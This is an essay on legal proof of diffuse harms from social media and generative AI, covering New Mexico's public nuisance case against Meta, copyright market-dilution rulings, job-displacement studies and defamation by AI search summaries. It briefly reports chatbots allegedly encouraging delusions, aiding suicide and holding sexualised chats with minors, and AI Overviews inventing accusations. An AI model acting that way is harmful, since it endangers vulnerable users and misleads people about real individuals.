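New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the trial's two phases, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting or hiding the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jury did not have to decide whether Instagram had made any child ill.

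Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second phase in May 2026. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court can order such a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but should not close it, interfere with what it makes or charge it for illnesses it did not cause. The judge accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

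Meta also argued that its services were private and so did not affect a public right. Biedscheid replied that the harm had spread into schools, hospitals and police work. A state education official testified that every school superintendent in New Mexico had reported problems with social media. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in hospital corridors while waiting for a psychiatric bed. A police commander explained that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of child abuse material because no Meta employee had looked at them first. These burdens on public services were much of the basis for treating harm to many individuals as harm to the public.

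The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. He analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, the share was 21%.

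| Problem | Share of cases attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |

Every figure is below 50%, so a teenager who sued with no other evidence would probably lose. The figures also describe social media as a whole. If Meta's platforms were responsible for a third of the effect, they would account for 7% of the children with a concern.

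Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable but did not depend on it. He wrote that even without the percentages, it was highly probable that features designed to hold teenagers' attention at all hours would make them more anxious, depressed and short of sleep. Meta's own documents supported this. One from 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Witnesses described a 2018 company report that called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". Outside researchers would probably not have seen these documents without the lawsuit.

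### The scientific dispute

Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's statistics. Biedscheid thought the first three experts' analysis was too restrictive and left out relevant evidence, and he noted that none of them regularly treated patients. He preferred the state's experts because they had considered the evidence as a whole. The judges in Brian Milward's benzene case disagreed over the same issue.

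He was right that the state did not need definitive proof in a civil case. His answer to McCrary is less satisfying. He wrote that McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete and that Ward had been more thorough, but he did not explain what McCrary's objections were or why they failed.

A survey taken at one time is weak evidence of causation. New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. But depression may have led some students to use social media more, and Ward could adjust only for influences the survey covered. The psychologist Jean Twenge, testifying for the state, answered that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and less depressed.

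But the experiments tend to find small effects, and Ward's estimates imply a fairly large one. If one in ten children has a concern because of social media, and these children make up 21% of all children with a concern, then about 48% of children have a concern and about 38% would have one without social media. If mental health scores are normally distributed and social media shifts everyone's score by the same amount, raising the share from 38% to 48% takes a shift of about 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than four times the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks.

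This doesn't show that Ward was wrong, because Allcott and colleagues studied adults, removed one platform and left everybody else online. Teenagers who have used several platforms for years could easily be affected more. Still, the gap is large enough that a court should want an explanation, and the ruling does not discuss it.

Meta also pointed to other causes of teenage distress. A report in evidence listed gun violence, poverty and isolation among the proposed explanations, and major depressive episodes had been rising fairly steadily since 2009. Biedscheid agreed that New Mexico's children faced many difficulties. He compared them to the "eggshell plaintiff" of injury law, who is unusually fragile but whom the defendant must still compensate for the full injury. The comparison is a good reply to the argument that the children were already vulnerable, but it does not help to show that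 Meta harmed them, because the eggshell rule applies only after a plaintiff has proved that the defendant caused an injury.

The harm in the sexual exploitation part of the case was much less diffuse. An internal Meta document from 2019 reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A head teacher described how a criminal had extorted his 15-year-old son on Instagram. The state could name victims and explain step by step how the recommendations had exposed children to predators. We can therefore learn less about proving purely statistical harm from New Mexico's victory than the headlines about mental health suggest.

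### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

When the second phase opened, Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* that New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion. The state's plan covered 15 years of prevention, screening and treatment. Biedscheid allowed five years because he thought a longer plan would treat harms that did not yet exist. He refused to make Meta pay for new clinics or hospitals, then reduced most of the remaining items to reflect Meta's market share.

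The New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not publish its arithmetic. If the state had spread its $3.7 billion evenly over 15 years, five years would have cost about $1.23 billion, and the $567 million fund is 46% of that. The 54% cut would have to account for both the buildings and the other companies' share of the harm. This reconstruction is rough because some of the costs fell mainly in the early years. Treatment takes $420 million of the fund and screening another $90 million.

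Biedscheid had written that Meta must abate the nuisance "to the extent of its contribution". He did not have to limit the order this way, and the court in *ConAgra*, which he followed on causation, had refused to do so. Meta had not offered a division of its own either. He reduced the amount anyway, based on the evidence and "equitable principles", a judge's traditional power to shape a fair remedy. The result is close to the House of Lords' compromise in *Barker*, which combined an easier test of causation with liability for only part of the harm.

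He never said what Meta's market share was or how he had measured it. The evidence included a 2024 survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% TikTok, 50% Instagram and 20% Facebook. But in explaining why Meta was liable, he wrote that what mattered was harmful use, not how often teenagers used each platform, and that school staff blamed Instagram more than any other. A share based on daily use could be very different from one based on bullying reports or lost sleep. Either Meta or the state could use this omission on appeal.

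The money is in addition to the jury's $375 million, for a total of $942 million according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, an analysis from a privacy professionals' association, describes the jury's sum as a penalty for past misconduct and compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up. The fund pays for services that affected teenagers and others can use, rather than compensating those teenagers directly.

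### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid found that Meta's recommendation algorithms could trap teenagers in harmful loops, and that recommending teenagers and adults to each other created the most serious risk of exploitation. He ordered Meta to stop recommending teenagers' accounts to adults they are not connected with. But he refused to make the company redesign the algorithms that choose what people see.

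He found the state's requests too vague for anyone to check whether Meta had complied. He also said they would interfere too much with its business, which he compared to putting the polluting factory under outside management. They would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 as well, he said, because they would change how Meta displays other people's posts. He left autoplay and infinite scrolling alone partly because competitors use them too, so teenagers might just move to another platform if only Meta had to remove them.

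The judge ordered changes that had less to do with content. Meta must stop most notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide the number of "likes" by default and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. It must also show regular warnings about the risks. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* points out that nobody knows how well these measures will work and that they protect only children in New Mexico. Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

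Free speech objections also apply to the finding of liability. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from the whole claim. Biedscheid answered that the state was suing over Meta's own design choices, not over its users' posts, and cited courts elsewhere that had made the same distinction. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, for example, an appeals court allowed a claim over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

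The line is harder to draw for a news feed. Infinite scrolling keeps a teenager awake only if the posts are interesting, so a critic could say that the state is really punishing Meta for publishing them. Biedscheid came close to conceding this when he held that autoplay, infinite scrolling and recommendations had clear free speech implications. He found Meta liable partly because of features that he then thought he could not order it to change. Making a company pay for treatment arguably does not dictate what anyone may read, but a $567 million bill may well lead the company to change its feed to avoid another. The oil companies make a similar argument when they call Boulder's claim for money a form of regulation.

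Some arguments that defeat a Section 230 defence may also strengthen a First Amendment defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, an appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect them. The First Amendment does protect a company's own expression. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez called the judgment against Meta historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online.

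### One young woman and forty-seven states

An individual suing the same company has to prove much more about herself. K.G.M., a young Californian, sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers had to show that the platforms were a substantial factor in her own depression and anxiety, while the defence blamed her troubled home life. In March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The case then went to appeal.

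The jury heard about K.G.M.'s childhood, medical history and use of each app, and could judge whether her story fitted the general evidence. New Mexico needed no such history for any child, and its abatement fund is about 95 times as large as her verdict. But K.G.M. would receive the money herself if her verdict survived, and she did not need an attorney general to bring a case.

Meta also agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. The average is about $360 million a state, less than half of New Mexico's total, but the states avoid the risk of losing on appeal. The settlement set no precedent because it did not decide whether social media is a public nuisance or which side's science was right, so, as with tobacco, a state that brings the next case will have to argue those points again.

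### What carries over to AI

New Mexico's case already involved AI to a small extent. Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18. Meta had expressed surprise that people misused the chatbots, and he replied that such misuse was to be expected.

Florida also sued OpenAI directly in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, their main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

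These allegations mostly concern identifiable injuries. If a chatbot helped someone plan a suicide, there is a victim, a date and probably a saved conversation. A state can build its case from such records, and it can prove deception much as New Mexico did before the jury, without estimating how ChatGPT has affected the population. A victory for the states would therefore do little to show that a court would accept proof of diffuse harm. To test that, a state would have to claim something like a small rise in loneliness among all its teenagers. It would need a survey like Ward's that asked about chatbots, preferably with answers from before most teenagers used them.

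Some features of AI would make a nuisance claim easier to win than those in the opioid cases. Johnson & Johnson lost control of its pills when it sold them, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it quickly. The objection about control is therefore much weaker, although it would still help a developer that publishes its model's weights. Section 230 is probably a weaker defence too, since a chatbot generates its own answers instead of displaying other people's posts. But if a state persuades a court to treat AI as a product, which would help it under product liability law, it could lose its nuisance claim where the law follows Ohio's approach.

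The harder question is whether diffuse AI harms interfere with a public right. Crowding out looks like the case of the hundred landowners on the stream. Thousands of illustrators may each lose income, but there is no public right to be free of competition. A state would have to point to some shared loss, and higher spending on unemployment benefits would probably not be enough, because ordinary business failures also raise it.

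Epistemic pollution fits public nuisance better. Everyone relies on a common stock of information, much as everyone may fish in a public river, and a state could show costs to public bodies, such as election offices that have to correct AI-generated rumours. But American courts have not recognised a general right to reliable information, and the First Amendment often protects false statements. A judge who would not interfere with Meta's news feed would be even more reluctant to decide how much falsehood the public should tolerate.

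Public nuisance is also harder to apply to gradual disempowerment than to smog or lead paint, because it relies on a government to represent the community, and governments are among the institutions handing decisions to AI. If an attorney general sued a developer for weakening human control over public life, the state's own agencies might be among the developer's largest customers.

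## Crowding out and the market dilution cases

Most private claims over crowding out also fail because nobody has a right to be free of competition, a principle that is centuries old. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from about 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but held that the rival had done them no legal wrong.

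This rule makes sense because almost every successful business takes customers from somebody, and if the losers could sue, buyers would rarely get anything cheaper or better. But the rule also means that proof of causation isn't enough. An illustrator could prove that image generators can take work from illustrators (general causation) and that they took hers (specific causation), and she would still lose because the law does not forbid taking customers.

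### The exception in copyright law

Copyright gives some of these people a claim, because developers copy books, songs and pictures to train their models. The owner of a work can sue over the copying without proving a lost sale. An American developer will usually reply that the copying was fair use. This defence depends mainly on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Lost sales matter under the last factor, which the Supreme Court has called the most important.

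The party that relies on fair use has the burden of proving it. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a developer must prove the defence as a whole, not each factor separately, and will find this hard without good evidence about the relevant markets. The copyright owner may have to identify those markets but does not have to prove that the copying harmed them. In principle, an author is therefore much better off than the families in the Bendectin cases, who had to prove causation.

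The test also makes it less important that many developers contribute to the harm. A judge considers both the damage one defendant did and what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, so a developer cannot escape liability merely by pointing out that its own model wrote a small share of the AI books on sale.

### Thirteen authors against Meta

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected their argument that Llama would give readers the books for free, because neither side's expert could make it reproduce more than 50 words of any book. He also refused to count Meta's unpaid licence fees for training as harm to the authors. Every fair use defendant has avoided paying for the disputed use, so counting that fee would decide every case in the copyright owner's favour.

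Chhabria was much more interested in market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market, even when it copies no particular work. In this theory, a developer trains on copyrighted books, which makes its model better at writing long, creative text. People use the model to produce huge numbers of books at little cost. Some readers buy these instead of the books in the training data, or never find the older books among the new ones. Authors then earn less and have less reason to write.

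Defendants in earlier fair use cases had usually made a single rival work or a tool for finding existing works, so this kind of indirect competition was too small to matter. Chhabria thought it mattered a great deal for a technology that can generate millions of works. He expected news articles and gardening guides to suffer more than memoirs. He wrote that AI books would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

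The next Agatha Christie, however, would have no claim if she published her first book after the developer trained its model, because the developer would not have copied her work. A salaried copywriter would have no claim either, because his employer owns what he writes. Only those who own works in the training data have a claim, and they include the famous authors whom AI threatens least.

Meta won because the authors had focused on arguments other than market dilution. Their complaint did not mention dilution, and their evidence for it was a short passage in an expert's report that cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books soon afterwards. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write competing books, how many sales such books took from these authors, and how much worse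 Llama would have been at writing them without copyrighted training data.

Meta raised fair use as a defence, and Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively ruled out future harm. But once Meta had produced some evidence of no harm, the authors needed evidence of their own to reach a jury. They asked him to infer the harm, as an appeals court had done when the Internet Archive gave away digital copies of whole books. He refused because inferring dilution required a much longer chain of assumptions. He admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

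Meta had the burden of persuasion, but it needed little evidence to meet its burden of production. Sales figures from soon after one model's release are weak evidence about a harm that builds up over years and comes from many models. Giving developers the burden of proof may therefore achieve little unless the law also requires them to produce good evidence.

### Language models and schoolchildren

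Two days earlier, William Alsup, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had rejected dilution altogether in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Three authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. Alsup placed the burdens of production and persuasion on Anthropic and assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, but he still found the training to be fair use. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also creates competitors, and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. On this view, an author would lose even with perfect evidence of displaced sales.

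Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies differently. Anthropic argued that the effect of one unbought book was too small to consider. Alsup answered that a court must ask what would happen if the law let everybody do the same, and he refused to excuse the library as fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement approved in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The settlement paid about $3,000 a book whether or not the book's sales had fallen, so the amount does not measure crowding out.

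Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. This shows that the harm may be much larger, but Alsup's objection was that it is the wrong kind of harm, since no author owns a genre. In Chhabria's favour, the statute refers to the effect on the potential market for a work and does not say that only infringing copies can cause it. He also argued that, unlike an ordinary rival, the developer benefits from the authors' own expression when its model competes with them.

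The US Copyright Office had supported the dilution theory about six weeks earlier, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training released in May 2025. The Office argued that the speed and scale of AI output threatened to dilute markets for works like those in the training data. Its example was thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used for training. The Office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory, and judges do not have to follow its advice.

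Writers' groups also disagree with each other. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* criticizes Alsup for ignoring the harm authors suffer when a market becomes saturated. The Authors Alliance, which wants fair use to protect research and creative reuse, opposes the dilution theory. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes the Alliance's warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If a scholar copied thousands of thrillers to study their plots and published a guide that helped people write new ones, a broad dilution rule might count those new thrillers against her. Chhabria's emphasis on scale offers some protection, but he did not say how many competing works it takes to dilute a market.

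### Rulings since June 2025

The first appeals court decision on AI training came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine and trained it using headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that using the headnotes this way was not fair use. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

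Ross's users never saw the headnotes. They saw passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. The judges therefore counted competition from a product whose output did not infringe, which fits Chhabria's approach better than Alsup's. But Ross's system did not generate text, and Thomson Reuters faced one rival with one product, so it did not have to show how a flood of works from many sellers had affected its sales.

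In April 2026, the same appeals court had sided with the defendant UpCodes, a website that had republished technical standards that governments had made part of their building codes. The trial judge had found the effect on the market for the standards "at best equivocal", according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* says the owner of the standards lost because it failed to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. As in *Kadrey*, weak evidence of market harm hurt the owner even though fair use was the defendant's defence.

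Music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). At a hearing on 21 October, she seemed open to the fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Publishers need those answers to prove market dilution, because they cannot show which AI lyrics compete with theirs without knowing what people use Claude to write.

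In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering OpenAI's motions for summary judgment in a group of copyright cases where dilution is in dispute. Kang counts 55 outside groups and individuals that have filed briefs, not including the Authors Alliance. One of them, the Copyright Alliance (2026), argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz* and that a market for training licences already exists. Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count lost training licences. By early December 2026, no appeals court had decided whether dilution by generative AI counts as market harm.

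### What a claimant would have to prove

An author who wanted to succeed where the thirteen failed would need evidence on four points.

| Point to prove | Useful evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the author's books fell | Sales before and after, compared with genres that AI writes badly | Tastes changed, or readers had less money |
| AI books make up much of the genre | A sample of new titles, checked for AI writing | Many AI books sell no copies |
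| Readers bought AI books instead | Purchase records, or experiments with real purchases | Those readers would have bought nothing |
| Training on protected books made the difference | Two similar models, one trained without those books | A model trained on other text would do as well |

Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world where language models exist but nobody trained them on copyrighted books. Suppose readers buy a million copies of romance novels a year, including 200,000 copies of novels written by AI. Without AI, the buyers of 120,000 of those copies would have bought a human author's book instead. If novels from a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would still have displaced 90,000 of those sales, training on copyrighted books accounts for the other 30,000, an average of three lost sales for each of 10,000 authors.

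A judge would have to decide whether this loss, less than 4% of human authors' sales, is substantial enough to defeat the defence. If it is, authors who registered their copyrights in time can claim statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, instead of the price of three books. Copyright law can therefore make a developer pay even when each author's loss is tiny, but the payment may be far larger than the loss.

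### What the displacement studies measure

The best evidence that AI reduces demand for human work comes from freelancing. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed about 1.4 million job posts on an online platform. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for jobs that AI was less able to do. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%. A general recession is an unlikely explanation because the study used less exposed jobs as a comparison.

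These results show crowding out, but that harm only partly matches the harm relevant to copyright law. Fair use depends partly on the effect on the market for the works the developer copied. A company that uses ChatGPT to write a brochure instead of hiring a copywriter may not reduce sales of anything the copywriter has already written. Someone who sells existing pictures through an image library has a better argument, because generated images may reduce sales of those pictures.

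In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied a large online image marketplace that began to accept AI pictures. The total number of images on sale then rose sharply, while the number of human-made ones fell. This is close to the harm that the dilution theory describes, because human and AI pictures were competing for the same buyers. But the study compared a market with AI pictures to one without them, so it could not separate the effect of training on copyrighted pictures from the effect of image generators in general.

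AI-generated music can make up a large share of new uploads but a small share of listening. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of all new uploads. Those tracks accounted for about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that bots rather than people played them. A musician who used the 34% figure to estimate lost listeners would greatly overstate the loss. Fake streams can still take money from musicians if a service divides a fixed pool of royalties by number of plays, though Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments.

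Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models spread, while average quality fell. This supports the claim that AI is flooding the book market, but does not show whose sales it reduced. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists know whether their income fell but can only guess why, and those who lost income may have been more likely to respond.

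*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of training on protected books. Trained writers and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, and 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages blind. When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. The further training and text generation cost about $81 per author.

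This is good evidence that training on a particular author's books can produce a more attractive substitute for that author's writing. It is not quite the comparison Chhabria wanted, because the models had probably seen many copyrighted books before the extra training. The readers also judged short passages and did not spend their own money. Nobody has yet traced the effect of training on one author's books through to her lost sales. A developer could test the effect of training by building two smaller models, one with copyrighted books and one without, but it has little reason to unless a court expects the evidence.

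### Publishers against Google

News publishers have tried competition law instead. Google's AI Overviews use material from publishers' websites to answer many searches at the top of the results page, so fewer readers may click through to those sites. Publishers say they cannot keep their articles out of these summaries without also making them harder to find in ordinary search results, which would lose them too much revenue.

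Losing readers is not enough to support an antitrust claim either. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling alley owners complained that a large company had bought failing rivals and kept them open. The US Supreme Court denied them damages because their loss came from increased competition. Publishers must therefore argue that Google is abusing its power over search to get their articles on unfair terms, rather than just offering a better product.

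Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, made this argument in a lawsuit it filed in Washington in September 2025. It could point to a 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission in mid-2025, and that December the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers or gave its own AI an advantage over rivals. In January 2026 the UK's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews while remaining in ordinary search.

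The Pew Research Center measured part of the alleged harm by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to one without. Google disputes that its AI features have cut traffic to websites dramatically. The comparison does not settle whether the summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, and people may have less need to click after asking those questions even without a summary.

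The European Commission has to prove that Google is dominant and that its conduct was capable of restricting competition, but not how much each publisher lost. This is easier than tracing lost readers to individual articles. The Commission can also order Google to change its terms for every publisher at once. But this approach works only where one company has enough power to impose terms on everyone else, so it would not help a novelist who loses readers to thousands of anonymous sellers of AI romances.

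## Epistemic pollution and gradual disempowerment

A publisher that loses readers to Google's AI summaries can count the lost visits. When a summary is wrong, its readers are harmed too, but most never find out, and those who do have rarely lost money. Epistemic pollution consists of many small harms like these. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to fit into the law, because people often give up their influence for sensible reasons.

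### Cheap text and what readers believe

Writing a plausible article used to take hours, so fluent prose with references was a rough sign that somebody had thought about the subject. A language model can produce such prose in seconds, whether or not the content is true. Readers then have more to check, and if checking takes too long, they may believe false things or stop believing true ones. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this epistemic erosion in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

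Synthetic text is already common. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and reported in October 2025 that AI had written about half of new articles by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. But in a companion study, humans had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. As with music uploads to Deezer, AI's share of what people see is much smaller than its share of what they publish. *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. A manual check of 100 of these flagged articles found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

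An AI-written article can be accurate, so these figures do not measure pollution. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries graded about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, cites tests in which Google's AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time. He multiplies that rate by more than 5 trillion Google searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second, which is too high if many searches produce no summary.

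Experiments on how chatbots affect belief have had mixed results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web, and their belief in misinformation fell.

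Pollution can also make a trusted source more valuable. Campante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted the news less afterwards, including the newspaper's own reporting, but they visited its website 2.5% more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions.

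Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about AI misinformation are overblown. People already have access to far more false content than they read, and a small group who seek it out do most of the reading, so extra supply should change little. This argument is strong for deliberate falsehoods but weaker for errors in search summaries, because someone who asks Google a factual question is not looking for false content. Still, none of these studies shows that a whole population believes more false things than it would without AI, which is roughly what a claimant would have to prove.

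### A false statement about someone, or to someone

Defamation law covers a false statement about an identifiable person that reaches someone else and damages the person's reputation. In 1952, a federal judge in New York let 15 of the 25 salesmen at the Neiman-Marcus department store sue over a book that insulted the store's staff. He dismissed a claim by 30 of the 382 saleswomen because the group was too large for readers to connect the insult with any one of them. A claim gets weaker as the statement covers more people, and no one has a defamation claim over a false statement about tides or tax rules.

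To prove fraud, a claimant usually has to show that the speaker made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have relied on it and lost money as a result. A developer rarely knows that a particular answer is false, and a reader who is slightly worse informed often can't name a decision they would have made differently.

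American securities law relaxes the reliance requirement. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), investors have been able to invoke a presumption that a public lie affected the share price and that they relied on that price. The presumption works because a share price combines many people's information into one number, but no comparable number tracks the reliability of public information.

Even a named victim of a false AI statement can lose in court. In 2023, ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit falsely accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist who requested the summary soon realized it was wrong. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and Walters admitted he had suffered no loss.

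### What the Munich publishers could prove

In a ruling of 28 May 2026, a Munich court gave much less weight to warnings. In January, someone had searched Google for a local publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme. The AI Overview said the publisher was known for disreputable practices, such as subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never happened. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, some of the accusations, including alleged ties to other named companies, did not appear in any of the pages the summary cited. The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

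German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to a falsehood, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead held Google directly liable. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that they reasoned that an AI Overview composes a new answer rather than listing other people's pages. Earlier courts had also spared search engines direct liability because the internet would be unusable without them, whereas people can manage without the summaries. Finally, the victim of an accusation that appears only in the summary has no website to sue, so nobody would be responsible if Google were not.

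Google says its summaries reflect information that already exists on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The Munich ruling is interim, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions about liability under different statutes, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the question in the Hamm case.

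The publishers' case was fairly easy to prove because they had records of three searches, and German law does not require proof of financial loss for an injunction. The order they won is correspondingly narrow. Google must stop repeating particular accusations about two companies or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the order provides no remedy for other people, such as someone who read a wrong summary about a medicine.

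Schneier hopes that liability will force Google to make its whole system more accurate. Google could instead correct only the errors that cost it money. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop mid-reply rather than print the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Filtering a name removes most of the legal risk without correcting the system's other errors.

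### A duty to avoid careless speech

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a duty that would not depend on finding a victim. They call output "careless speech" when it sounds plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Unlike a lie, it involves no intent to deceive. Each instance may be trivial, but Wachter and colleagues expect that many together will degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform, with particular risks for science and education.

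In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular sectors. They propose a broader duty for language model providers, with open, democratic processes for deciding how to align models with the truth. They base this duty partly on those of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries.

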